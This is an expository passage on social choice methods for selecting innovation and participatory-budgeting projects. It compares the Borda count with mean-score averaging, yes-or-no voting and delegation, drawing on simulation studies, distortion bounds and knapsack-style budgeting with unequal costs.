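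The Mallows model leaves out hard-to-judge projects like the one in the previous section, which can make the Borda rule worse as panels grow.

### Choosing several projects

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah started from a selection problem in the online game EteRNA. Thousands of players proposed designs for RNA molecules each week, but a laboratory could make only a few of them. Players voted by naming their favourites, and the laboratory made the designs with the most votes. Such a selection should include at least one excellent design, because the laboratory will then identify it.

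Voting theorists have proved that when p is close enough to one half, choosing the m projects with the most Borda points gives a group the best chance of including the top project, and also the best chance of selecting exactly the m best projects. They call this rule k-Borda, where k is the number of winners. It is the same as the Borda rule when all projects cost the same.

The same calculation can also cover portfolio value, which differs from both of these goals. If a project's value depends only on its true place in the order, then when p is close to one half, its expected value increases with its Borda points. The k-Borda portfolio therefore also has the greatest expected value.

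The proof applies only when p is extremely close to one half. For three projects and five evaluators, p must be within 0.00001 of one half, although Borda remained the better choice up to p = 0.594 in the earlier example. Simulations give a better idea of how far the result extends. With ten projects, ten evaluators and p = 0.55, Procaccia and colleagues found that Borda included the top project almost as often as the best possible method, and clearly beat plurality, Kemeny and several other rules. At p = 0.6, Borda still did best, but by a smaller margin because most rules were very accurate.

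All of these simulations used Condorcet's assumptions about errors, so they don't show how k-Borda performs when expertise varies. They also compared k-Borda only with other ranking rules. The model contains no scores, so it can't show whether the group would do better to average scores.

### How much total benefit do rankings capture?

If people disagree because a project affects them differently, the group may want the greatest total utility, which is the sum of everyone's benefits. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule maximises total utility, for some way of assigning utilities to votes, exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some pattern of errors. Borda points, for example, can stand for utilities or for the logarithms of the probabilities in Conitzer and Sandholm's model. How well a rule serves this goal in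 practice depends on how closely the assigned utilities match real ones.

Social utility efficiency measures this on average over many simulated elections:

Social utility efficiency = (average utility of the winner − average utility of a random choice) / (average utility of the best option − average utility of a random choice)

A rule that always picks the best option scores 100%, and a lottery scores 0%. In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) estimated this measure in simulated elections. He also estimated Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

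A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle* (Van Newenhizen, 1992) proves that no other scoring rule is more likely to put the Condorcet winner first if every combination of votes is equally likely. Accurate Democracy, a website about voting methods, reproduces Merrill's figures for how often different rules elect the Condorcet winner, when there is one, among five candidates. With random preferences, Borda did so 85% of the time and plurality 60%. In eight other set-ups, where voters preferred candidates close to their own political positions, Borda's rate was between 84% and 92%, and plurality's was between 21% and 81%.

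High Condorcet efficiency doesn't guarantee high total utility. In Merrill's random elections, a rule that always chose the candidate with the greatest total utility would have elected the Condorcet winner only 78% of the time.

For a very large group, we can calculate Borda's social utility efficiency directly. Suppose each person's utility for each project is an independent draw from a uniform distribution, in which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The efficiency is then the correlation between the points a person gives a project and how far its utility lies above that person's average:

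Social utility efficiency of Borda = √(n/(n + 1))

This gives 87% for three projects, 91% for five and 95% for ten. Its square, n/(n + 1), is the relative efficiency of rank sums that the previous section gave for uniform errors.

Apesteguia and colleagues proved in 2011 that, under these assumptions, no rule that uses only rankings gives a higher total utility on average than the Borda count. This is because the average utilities of successive places are evenly spaced, as Borda points are. With four projects, the average utilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each extra point corresponds to 0.2 more utility on average.

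The best points are different when a few utilities are very high. If utilities follow an exponential distribution, where small values are common and large ones rare, the four averages are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. On a scale from 3 to 0, the best points would be about 3, 1.4, 0.5 and 0. A group that expects one or two outstanding projects therefore has a reason to give first place more weight than Borda does.

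### When large groups get it right

Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, gives conditions under which a scoring rule almost certainly finds the option with the greatest total utility in a large enough population. One version allows people's rankings to follow any pattern, including strong agreement within groups. It makes these assumptions about the utilities behind the rankings:

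- Each place in a ranking has a typical utility, and people's actual utilities vary randomly around it, whichever project is in that place.
- Some people may care more about the whole decision than others, but not in a way that is connected with which projects they prefer.
- The best project leads the next by at least a fixed amount per person, however large the population.

The random variation then averages out, so a project's total utility gets close to the sum of the typical utilities for the places voters gave it. A scoring rule calculates this sum if its points for each place match the typical utility of that place. Borda points match if the typical utilities are evenly spaced.

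In another version, people's utilities are random and no project is expected to be better than the others. As the population grows, the average benefit per person becomes nearly the same for every project. Any choice will then be close to the best in benefit per person, so a near-best result is little evidence that the rule works well. In the uniform example with ten projects, Borda misses about 5% of the possible gain over a random choice, even in a very large group.

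In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) reaches similar conclusions for approval voting and for every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, so his results are not specific to Borda either.

The assumption about typical utilities is the hardest to meet when choosing projects. It fails if one project brings exceptional benefits to the people who rank it first. In the four-project example, D does this for evaluator 3 if the scores are real benefits. A panel of three or even ten people is also too small for such differences to average out.

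### The worst case

Distortion measures how badly a rule can go wrong. It is the total utility of the best project divided by the total utility of the project the rule chooses, at its largest over all possible rankings and all utilities that fit them. If a rule's distortion is 4, the project it chooses always provides at least a quarter of the best project's total utility. In the standard version, each person's utilities add up to 1, so everyone has equal weight. Choosing the project with the highest average utility would give a distortion of 1.

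The Borda count has unlimited distortion. Suppose three people rank four projects like this:

| Place | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | D |
| Second | B | B | B |
| Third | C | D | A |
| Last | D | A | C |

B wins with 6 points, and the others have 4 each. But if each person cares only about their first choice, A, C and D each have a total utility of 1, while B has none.

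Plurality can't fail this badly. With n projects, the winner is first on at least 1/n of the lists, and each of those people must give it a utility of at least 1/n. Its total utility is therefore at least 1/n² of the greatest possible amount, so the distortion is at most n², or 16 for four projects. By this measure, plurality is about as good as any rule that doesn't use chance, even though it uses only each person's first choice.

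The largest possible loss for a particular set of rankings can be much smaller than a rule's worst case over all rankings. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast way to calculate the loss for a given set. It proves that this loss is always largest when each person values some number of their top projects equally and the rest at zero, so only these patterns need checking.

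The rankings in the four-project example from the first section were A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; and D, A, B, C. If there is money for only one project, Borda picks A. In the worst case, the first evaluator values all four projects equally, at 0.25 each, and the other two value only their first choices, B and D, at 1 each. A then has a total utility of 0.25, and B and D each have 1.25, so the distortion is 5.

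### Why errors can improve the guarantee

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show that Borda's worst case becomes much milder if people make random errors when they rank. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a person ranks project X above project Z depends on how much more that person values X:

Chance of ranking X above Z = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × (utility of X − utility of Z)))

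A higher λ means fewer errors. For very large groups, Alipour and Goyal prove that Borda's distortion is at most:

λ × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

This limit is the same however many projects are on the list. Gölz and colleagues (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, had already proved a lower bound for lists of three or more. Together, the two formulas give these ranges:

| λ | Chance of ranking a project worth 1 above one worth 0 | Borda's distortion |
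|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | between 1.1 and 2.2 |
| 5 | 99% | between 3.5 and 5.1 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | between 8.0 and 10.0 |

Errors help because they carry information about how strongly people feel. The weaker someone's preference for X over Z, the more often they will rank the two the wrong way round. Across a large group, the share of people who rank X higher therefore reflects the strength of their preferences. In the earlier example, people who care only about their first choice would put the other three in random order, so B wouldn't come second on every list. As errors become rarer, this information disappears and the guarantee weakens.

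Plurality does worse than Borda in this model because its distortion can grow with the number of projects. The reversal depends on a very large group and on errors that have the same spread for every person and project. A small panel judging a mix of familiar and unfamiliar projects meets neither condition.

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem, in which a computer predicts how people would rank the options and then combines the predicted rankings. They proved that Borda is robust to prediction errors, meaning that its result for the predicted rankings is likely to match its result for people's true rankings.

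### Why the average and the worst case disagree

Borda looks excellent when judged by social utility efficiency and useless when judged by standard distortion, because the two measures rest on opposite assumptions about what the rankings leave out. In the random simulations, a second place is usually worth a good deal, and projects that many people rank second are not especially likely to be ones they value little. Standard distortion allows for cases where they are, and in the example every second place is worthless.

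Whether this could happen to a real group depends on why its members disagree. If the three people in the example stand for communities that would each benefit from only one project, B is worthless and Borda makes the worst possible choice. If they are experts trying to identify the same best project, the same rankings are good evidence for B, which beats each of the others by two votes to one. In Condorcet's model with p = 0.6, B has a 42% chance of being the best project, and the other three have 19% each.

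## Which rule selects better innovation projects in simulation?

The members of a panel choosing innovation projects give scores and differ in expertise. Most theorems about the Borda count leave out one of these features, but simulations can include both.

### From approving projects to choosing among them

The usual starting point is the model of how firms evaluate opportunities in *Organizational Decision Making* (Csaszar and Eggers, 2013). It compares four procedures: one person decides, the firm delegates each decision to an expert, the members take a majority vote, or the firm averages their opinions. Evaluators approve or reject projects one at a time, without comparing them.

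Delegation works best in this model if the members have diverse expertise, that expertise suits the firm's environment, and the firm can send each project to the right person. Otherwise voting or averaging may be best, depending on how widely the members' knowledge is spread. Böttcher and Klingebiel say that majority voting usually leads to better approval decisions than averaging.

With a limited budget, a project also has to be better than others on the same list. Rankings then become useful, since they contain information only when there is more than one project to compare.

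Böttcher and Klingebiel therefore extended the model to choosing m projects from a list of n, and added the Borda rule to the procedures. According to the abstract of their study, published in *Organization Science* in 2025, ranking often does better than averaging or voting, especially when a group can fund only a few projects out of many.

### How the simulation works

Each project has a true value and a type. The type is a position on a line from 0 to 10 that represents fields of knowledge, and each evaluator's expertise is a position on the same line. On the innovation board of a drug company, for example, the positions could stand for different groups of diseases. The further a project is from an evaluator's expertise, the less accurately that evaluator judges it:

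Perception error = |project type − evaluator's expertise|

The main simulations have three evaluators and 100 projects, with enough money to fund 10 or 30. True values are equally likely to fall anywhere from −5 to 5, and types anywhere from 0 to 10. The evaluators' expertise lies at 5 − β, 5 and 5 + β, where β is the panel's knowledge breadth. Böttcher and Klingebiel took most of these settings from Csaszar and Eggers to make the results comparable. They averaged each result over 200,000 runs.

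The table gives the three evaluators' perception errors for some types of project:

| Project type | β = 0 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 2.5, 5, 7.5 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 2.5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 2.5 | 5, 0, 5 |

At β = 0, all three evaluators know the same field. They judge projects in that field perfectly and projects at either end of the line poorly. At β = 5, nearly every project has an evaluator who understands it fairly well, but another who hardly understands it.

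The mean-score rule copes badly with this mixture. Adding up the squared perception errors of the three evaluators and dividing by nine gives:

Variance of the error in a project's mean score = (type − 5)²/3 + 2β²/9

The second term is the same for every project and grows with β. Spreading out the panel's expertise therefore makes every mean score less accurate. This holds even for projects that now have a specialist on the panel, because the mean gives every score the same weight.

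These errors are large. At β = 0, they account for half of the variance in each evaluator's scores, so two evaluators' scores correlate at about 0.5. At β = 5, the correlations are only 0.2 to 0.3.

### One case with three projects

The first section used a small case from this study, in which one very low score stops the mean-score rule, but not the Borda rule, from choosing the best project. The full case also includes each project's type, which explains where the errors come from. All three evaluators have an expertise of 5, and there is money for one project.

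| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Type | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Perception error | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Evaluator 1's score | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Evaluator 2's score | −11.7 | 2.0 | −4.1 |
| Evaluator 3's score | 4.4 | 2.0 | −1.8 |
| Mean score | −0.07 | 2.00 | −0.13 |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scores above zero | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Project 2 matches the panel's expertise exactly, so everyone scores it correctly. The other two are as far from that expertise as a project can be.

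The last row shows why a good procedure for approving projects can be a poor one for choosing among them. If the group approved every project with a majority of positive scores, it would approve projects 1 and 2. If it used the mean instead, it would reject project 1. But when there is money for only one project, project 2 has the most votes, so voting leads to the same mistake as averaging.

Evaluator 2's score for project 1 is 14.7 too low, which is nearly three times the perception error. An error that low or lower occurs about once in 600 scores. If the evaluators scored these three projects repeatedly, with new errors each time, the mean-score rule would find the best project in 55% of cases and the Borda rule in 50%. This example shows how the Borda rule can do better, but the mean-score rule does better on average when the list is this short and the evaluators have identical expertise.

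### How much value is at stake?

With 100 projects, the Borda rule performs better. The earlier figures for how often each rule funds the best project, 63% and 58%, are for β = 0 and ten funded projects. Böttcher and Klingebiel also counted how often each rule selects the second-best project, the third-best and so on. The Borda rule is more likely to select the top projects, while the mean-score rule's chances of selecting a project decline more gradually down the ranking.

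A portfolio can miss the best project and lose little value. In a list of 100, the k-th best project is worth 5 − 10k/101 on average, which gives 4.9 for the best, 4.0 for the tenth-best and 3.9 for the eleventh-best. If the eleventh-best replaces the best, the portfolio loses 1.0 out of a possible 44.6. Portfolio values are therefore a better measure of how much such misses matter than the percentages are.

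Böttcher and Klingebiel present portfolio values as curves, but one can calculate several of them from the model's definitions. These are approximate values for β = 0:

| How the group chooses | 10 funded | 30 funded |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| By one evaluator's scores | 30 | 78 |
| By counting positive scores from three evaluators | 28 | 83 |
| By mean scores from three evaluators | 38 | 92 |
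| By the best possible use of the three evaluators' scores | 40 | 93 |
| With perfect knowledge of true values | 45 | 104 |

A group that knows every perception error makes the best possible use of the scores by funding the projects with the highest posterior means, as described in the section on errors. This row is therefore also a ceiling for the Borda rule. With ten projects funded, the ceiling is about 5% above the mean-score portfolio. The Borda rule does better than the mean-score rule in this setting, so its advantage is at most about 5%. With 30 projects funded, the advantage is less than 1%.

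When everyone on the panel has the same expertise, the choice between ranks and mean scores matters much less than having several evaluators. Going from one evaluator to three raises the value of a ten-project portfolio by more than a quarter under the mean-score rule, but that gain is lost if the same three people give a yes or no instead of a score.

The potential advantage is much larger on a panel with broad expertise. At β = 5, the mean-score portfolio of ten projects is worth only about 32, because every mean score includes large errors. The Borda rule also loses value as β grows, but it stays ahead of the mean-score rule. It is the best rule in the study up to a β of about 2. Beyond that, delegation does better, provided each project goes to the evaluator who knows its field best.

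### Budget size and the number of candidates

Böttcher and Klingebiel also varied the length of the list and the number of projects the group could fund. For a panel of three with identical expertise, they found two situations in which the mean-score rule does better:

- **Short lists.** With money for one project, the mean-score rule wins if there are fewer than about ten candidates. Ranking loses more information on a short list, and fewer projects have the chance to come first through a lucky error.
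- **Generous budgets.** The mean-score rule also wins if the group can fund most of the list. It then mainly has to avoid the worst projects, and an overrated project of middling value probably deserves funding anyway.

When the group can fund every project, both rules give the same result.

Neither exception holds when the panel has broad expertise. At β = 5, the Borda rule does better for every combination of budget and list length simulated, even with two candidates and money for one. The results for β = 2.5 are consistent with this.

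The result for two candidates may seem surprising, since the Borda rule is then a simple majority vote. An example with two projects of type 0 shows how it comes about. Suppose one is worth 2 more than the other:

| Panel | Perception errors | Mean-score rule is right | Borda rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 69% | 66% |
| β = 5 | 0, 5, 10 | 65% | 83% |

On the broad panel, the specialist always votes for the better project, so the group picks the worse one only if both other members vote for it. The mean-score rule averages the specialist's correct judgement with two scores that contain large errors, and the group makes slightly worse decisions than it did before the specialist joined.

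The rules rank in the same order when the budget covers only one or three projects as when it covers ten. Funding a few proposals from a long list therefore favours the Borda rule most, however broad the firm's panel. But a foundation that can fund four projects from a shortlist of six should consider how similar its evaluators' expertise is before choosing a rule.

### The number of evaluators

The mean-score rule starts to select better projects than the Borda rule when a panel has about ten evaluators, because some projects are harder to judge than others. This happens even on panels with broad expertise.

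For very large panels at β = 0, Böttcher and Klingebiel report how far the mean-score rule is ahead in portfolio value:

| Number of evaluators | Mean-score rule's lead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.57% |
| 200 | 2.86% |
| 500 | 3.06% |
| 1,000 | 3.12% |

The lead levels off at about 3% because the mean-score rule is already close to perfect with 100 evaluators and can't improve much. With 1,000 evaluators, the mean-score portfolio of ten projects is worth about 44.5, so the Borda portfolio must be worth about 43. A group that uses the Borda rule therefore gets nearly all the available value, even where the rule is clearly second best.

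Few organisations could assemble such a panel. Böttcher and Klingebiel mention IBM's iFundIT programme, in which 25 employees reviewed projects, though not all reviewed every one. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on a firm's panel size. A panel of 25 is large enough for the mean-score rule to perform best, but the rule's advantage should still be small.

In the simulation, the Borda rule needs about 13 evaluators to do as well as three specialists who each judge only the projects closest to their own field. The mean-score rule needs about 15. Yes-or-no voting needs 45 or more to compete with the specialists at every level of knowledge breadth.

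### Why yes-or-no votes produce ties

In the voting procedure, each evaluator votes for every project with a perceived value above zero, and the group funds the projects with the most votes. With three evaluators, a project can get only 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes, so 100 projects will produce many ties.

Böttcher and Klingebiel counted how many projects get all three votes. The other columns follow approximately from the model's symmetry around zero, which makes three votes as common as none and two as common as one:

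| Knowledge breadth | 3 votes | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 31 | 19 | 19 | 31 |
| β = 2.5 | 28 | 22 | 22 | 28 |
| β = 5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 23 |

At β = 0, a group with money for ten projects therefore has to draw lots among about 31 tied for first place. These are worth 2.8 each on average, so ten of them are worth about 28. With money for 30, the group can fund nearly all of them and ties matter less, which is why voting does relatively better with a larger budget. A larger panel also reduces ties, because it allows more possible totals. Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest another partial remedy, letting each evaluator approve only as many projects as the group can fund.

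Besides producing ties, voting at β = 0 hardly improves even if the panel becomes ten times larger, because a vote records whether a project seems worthwhile and not how valuable it seems. Consider a project that is worth 1 and has a perception error of 0.2. Practically every evaluator scores it above zero and so votes for it. A project worth 5 with a perception error of 5 gets a positive score from only 84% of evaluators. The project worth 1 will probably finish ahead however many people vote.

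Like the Borda rule, voting limits the harm from wild scores, because no evaluator can give a project more than one vote. As expertise becomes broader, the mean-score portfolio loses value faster than the voting portfolio, and with money for 30 projects the two end up close in value.

### Unfamiliar projects and rare successes

A firm's knowledge can become outdated. Csaszar and Eggers used the example of Polaroid, whose expertise in analogue photography became less useful for judging projects once the market moved to digital cameras. In the simulations, such a change shifts the project types along the line while the evaluators stay where they are.

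Böttcher and Klingebiel tried types from 5 to 15, which only partly overlap with the panel's expertise, and types from 15 to 25, which lie entirely outside it. At β = 0, the mean-score portfolio of ten projects is worth about 38 in the original setting, 27 after the smaller shift and 15 after the larger one. They found that the Borda rule's performance falls less. With types from 5 to 15, it outperforms even perfect delegation up to a β of about 5, compared with about 2 in the original setting. They therefore advise a firm with similar experts in a rapidly changing market to use ranks.

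The researchers also changed how true values are distributed, keeping them between −5 and 5:

| Distribution of true values | What the list looks like | Best possible value, 10 funded | Best possible value, 30 funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally many projects at every level | 44.6 | 104.0 |
| Truncated normal | Most projects worth close to zero | 17.3 | 34.5 |
| Power law | About 70% worth less than zero, 5% worth more than 4 | 39.5 | 67.5 |

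The differences between the rules were much the same as before, except that voting did much better with the truncated normal distribution. When most projects are worth about zero, a large part of the task is finding the ones worth more than nothing, and a yes-or-no vote is suited to that.

The power-law case is much milder than venture capital, where one investment can bring in more than all the others together. No project is worth more than 5, and with 100 projects about five are worth more than 4, so a group that misses the best one can fund another that is nearly as good. The simulations don't include a list on which one project is worth fifty times as much as the next. On such a list, a very high score could indicate exceptional value, and the Borda rule would hide it.

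### Assumptions that favour one rule or the other

Scores in the model have no limits, so they can fall outside the range of possible true values. An evaluator with a perception error of 10 may score a project at 12, although no project is worth more than 5. At β = 0, about 6 of the 100 projects have mean scores above 5. At β = 5, about 11 do, so a group that funds the ten projects with the highest mean scores would typically fund only projects whose mean scores exceed the highest possible true value.

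Much of the Borda rule's advantage comes from this feature. Evaluators in the model report their raw impressions, however little they know about a project's field. A real evaluator who knows that the best projects are worth about 5 but doesn't understand the one at hand might score it near the average instead. A scale with fixed ends would have a similar effect. In both cases the mean-score rule should do better than it does in the simulations, though Böttcher and Klingebiel didn't test this.

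Errors are also independent, even when all three evaluators have the same expertise (β = 0). In practice, people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. If their errors were identical, their rankings would be too, and both rules would select the same portfolio. Shared errors would therefore tend to make the two rules' selections more similar on a small panel.

Shared errors would also weaken the case for averaging on a large panel, since averaging can't remove them. The mean-score rule might then overtake the Borda rule only on panels much larger than ten, or not at all.

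The evaluators in the model never talk to each other, whereas most committees discuss proposals before deciding. Böttcher and Klingebiel expect the Borda rule to cope well with the agreement that discussion produces, because it does well when evaluators are similar. But similar evaluators in the model share a field of expertise and still make separate errors. The model doesn't include the effects of discussion on those errors. Discussion can make errors more alike, for instance if everyone adopts the first speaker's view, or correct them, for instance if a specialist explains to the others why a project won't work.

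The simulated evaluators are also honest, so none of them exaggerates a score to help a favourite project. This assumption probably favours the mean-score rule, because an evaluator who exaggerated could move a mean score by any amount, although rankings can be manipulated too.

Some other simplifications have less obvious effects. Each project's value is independent of what else the group funds, so two projects never duplicate or support each other. Expertise has only one dimension, while a real project might require knowledge of both engineering and environmental law. Böttcher and Klingebiel don't expect more dimensions to change the order of the rules, but leave the question to future research. Evaluators also score each project separately, and the computer turns the scores into ranks. People who had to rank 100 projects directly would probably make additional mistakes.

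Later work has mostly built on the model rather than tested it. In *Efficient Portfolio Selection through Preference Aggregation with Quicksort and the Bradley–Terry Model*, Ge, Böttcher and colleagues (2025) treat it as an established extension of the approval model and look for ways to compare projects that demand less of evaluators. Böttcher also co-wrote the 2024 study of public projects by Ge and colleagues, so neither paper is an independent check. The code for the original simulations is public, so others could fairly easily add shared errors, limited scales or a few exceptional projects and see whether the Borda rule still performs best.

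## What changes when projects have different costs?

When all projects cost the same, a group only has to rank them and fund from the top. When costs differ, one expensive project can use up money that would have paid for several cheaper ones, so the group also has to weigh each project's value against its cost.

### The knapsack problem

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose project i has value vᵢ and cost wᵢ, and the budget is W. Let xᵢ be 1 if the group funds the project and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then:

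Maximise Σᵢ xᵢvᵢ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ ≤ W

The best portfolio may leave money unspent. Ge and colleagues give an example with five items and a weight limit of 15. One set of four items weighs 12 and is worth 30, while another set of four weighs 15 but is worth only 28.

For a few dozen projects, a computer can find the best portfolio by dynamic programming. The program adds projects to its calculation one at a time and records the best value it can reach with every budget b up to W. For each new project i it compares two options and keeps the better one:

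- **Leave it out:** the best value from the earlier projects with budget b
- **Put it in:** vᵢ plus the best value from the earlier projects with budget b − wᵢ

Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget, poses the same problem, except that the city has to work out each project's value from people's votes. In an ordinary knapsack problem, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains, the value of each item is given.

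### How each rule fills the knapsack

The mean-score rule needs little adjustment. Each project's mean score is an estimate of its value, so Ge and colleagues use it in place of vᵢ and compute the best portfolio.

Borda points are harder to use because they aren't amounts of value. Ge and colleagues first have each evaluator rank the projects by perceived value per unit of cost, since a cheap project of moderate value may be a better buy than an expensive one of high value. They add up the points as usual, which gives a total sᵢ for each project. Then they multiply by cost:

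Maximise Σᵢ xᵢsᵢwᵢ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ ≤ W

Multiplying a project's Borda points by its cost would give its value if the points measured value per unit of cost, but they only reflect how projects rank on it. When all costs are equal, the multiplication doesn't change the ranking, so the group funds the projects with the most points.

### The simulation

Ge and colleagues simulated 30 projects whose true values were the whole numbers from 1 to 30, with a budget of 15. Either three or nine evaluators judged the projects, each representing a group of stakeholders. As in Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, perception errors came from the distance between a project's type and an evaluator's expertise. Each result is an average over 500,000 random draws of the project types.

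They compared two cost patterns, both with a total cost of 30:

- **Equal costs.** Every project costs 1, so the group can fund 15. The best portfolio contains projects 16 to 30 and is worth 345.
- **Falling costs.** The more valuable a project is, the less it costs. Project 1 costs 1.94 and project 30 only 0.06. The best portfolio contains projects 10 to 30 and is worth 420.

| Costs | Evaluators | Perception errors | Borda rule compared with mean-score rule |
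|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 or 9 | Normal size | As good or better |
| Falling | 3 or 9 | Normal size | Worse |
| Equal | 3 | Four times as large | Better at large β |
| Falling | 3 | Four times as large | Better at large β |

The second row stands out, but the loss is small. With three evaluators, the Borda portfolio was worth between 404 and 417, depending on knowledge breadth, or 96% to 99% of the best possible value. An approximate calculation from the model's definitions puts the mean-score portfolio at about 419 when all three evaluators have the same expertise.

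The figures Ge and colleagues report don't support their claim that the Borda count is the worst of their twelve rules in this setting. Yes-or-no voting produced portfolios worth 217 to 275, and a rule based on z-scores, which measure how far a score lies from the evaluator's average, produced 189 to 191.

They also write that methods which convert values into scores, such as the Borda count, fall behind when three evaluators differ widely in expertise. Yet they report that with equal costs the Borda rule beats the mean-score rule and performs well even when expertise differs widely. No rule could improve on the mean-score rule by much more than 1% when costs are equal, because its portfolio is worth about 344 out of 345 at β = 0 and about 341 at β = 5.

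### Why multiplying points by cost loses value

To explain the Borda rule's weaker result, Ge and colleagues use three projects and a budget of 1. Everyone judges the projects perfectly, so all evaluators give the same ranking:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value per unit of cost | 100 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Borda points from each evaluator | 2 | 1 | 0 |
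| Points × cost | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Projects 1 and 3 together cost 1 and are worth 11. But their points multiplied by cost total only 0.2, compared with 1 for project 2 alone, so the group funds project 2 and gets a portfolio worth 2.

Project 1 offers 50 times as much value per unit of cost as project 2 but gets only twice as many Borda points. Multiplying those points by cost then makes project 1, the cheap one, look almost worthless. Ge and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the Borda count's narrow range of points, which fails to show how good an exceptional project is.

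That is only part of the explanation, because the same ranking can lead to the right choice. Suppose the group funds projects in order of Borda points and skips any that no longer fit. It funds project 1, skips project 2 because only 0.9 of the budget is left, and funds project 3, for a portfolio worth 11. If it stopped at the first project that didn't fit, it would still get 10. The ranking contains enough information here, and the group loses value only when it treats the points as amounts.

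The same thing can happen in the simulation with falling costs. If everyone judges all 30 projects correctly, multiplying points by cost leads to the best portfolio, worth 420. Now suppose every evaluator makes one mistake and scores project 8 at 11 instead of 8. This moves it up two places in every ranking, just ahead of project 10.

Projects 11 to 30 cost 13.55 together, which leaves 1.45. Project 10 costs 1.35 and fits. Project 8 costs 1.48, so it would fit only if the group dropped something else. The cheapest project to drop is project 30, which is also the most valuable:

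| | Points from each evaluator | Cost | Points × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 8 | 9 | 1.48 | 13.4 |
| Project 10 | 8 | 1.35 | 10.8 |
| Project 30 | 29 | 0.06 | 1.9 |

Adding project 8 and dropping project 30 raises the total by 11.5, while adding project 10 raises it by only 10.8. The computer therefore drops project 30, the best on the list, to make room for project 8, which should not be in the portfolio. The resulting portfolio is worth 388. With the same mistaken scores, the mean-score rule finds the best portfolio, and so does funding projects in order of Borda points.

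Modest errors about projects near the cutoff are common in the simulation, so they probably account for much of the Borda rule's loss. Ge and colleagues didn't simulate funding projects in order of points, so nobody has measured how much of the loss that method would prevent.

### Why the starting point of the scale matters

With equal costs, it makes no difference whether last place earns 0 points or 1. This is no longer true once the group multiplies points by cost. Suppose the budget is 10, all evaluators agree, and any two of these projects together would cost too much:

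| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 60 | 45 | 12 |
| Cost | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Value per unit of cost | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Points × cost, with 2, 1 and 0 points | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Points × cost, with 3, 2 and 1 points | 15 | 18 | 6 |

On the first scale the group funds A, and on the second it funds B, which is worth less. Adding a constant to all points raises each portfolio's score by that constant times the portfolio's total cost, so it favours portfolios that use more of the budget. The evaluators' rankings don't determine which constant is right, so a group that multiplies points by cost makes an arbitrary choice that can change the result. Funding projects in order of points avoids this, because adding a constant doesn't change the order.

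### Funding in order of points

Some cities already combine the Borda count with this simpler way of spending the money. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, describe an online platform from Stanford University that has hosted more than 150 budgeting votes, mostly for local governments and foundations in the United States. In one of its ballot formats, residents rank a limited number of projects by value for money. The platform adds up the Borda points and allocates the budget to projects in order of their totals.

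The organisers still have to decide what to do when the next project doesn't fit in the remaining budget. Gelauff and Goel give an example with a budget of $100 and three projects that cost $70, $50 and $30, ranked from most points to fewest. After funding the first, the organisers can give the remaining $30 to the second as partial funding, skip to the third and fund it fully, or save the money for next year.

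If projects can be partially funded, funding them in order of value per unit of cost until the budget runs out gives the best portfolio, provided the order is right. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* uses this fact to justify asking voters about value for money.

 Boston used a paper ballot of this kind in 2016, which *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reproduces.

Funding projects in order of value per unit of cost can go wrong if the group must fund each project fully or not at all. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) notes that adding projects in order of rank doesn't always give the best set. Suppose the budget is 10, project P costs 1 and is worth 3, and project Q costs 10 and is worth 20. P offers more value per unit of cost, so the group funds it first, can no longer afford Q, and gets a value of 3 instead of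 20. With accurate scores, the mean-score rule would choose Q.

The possible loss is smaller when every project is cheap compared with the budget. If the order is right, the portfolio's value falls short of the best possible by at most the value of the first project that didn't fit. In the falling-cost simulation that would be project 9, so a group with accurate rankings could lose at most 9 out of 420.

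Gelauff and Goel also used several methods to recount 31 real elections with ranked ballots, to test how much the exact method matters. Five versions of the Borda count, which differed mainly in how they treated projects voters left unranked, led to similar budgets. On a scale where 1 means that two methods divide the money in identical proportions, every pair of versions scored at least 0.90.

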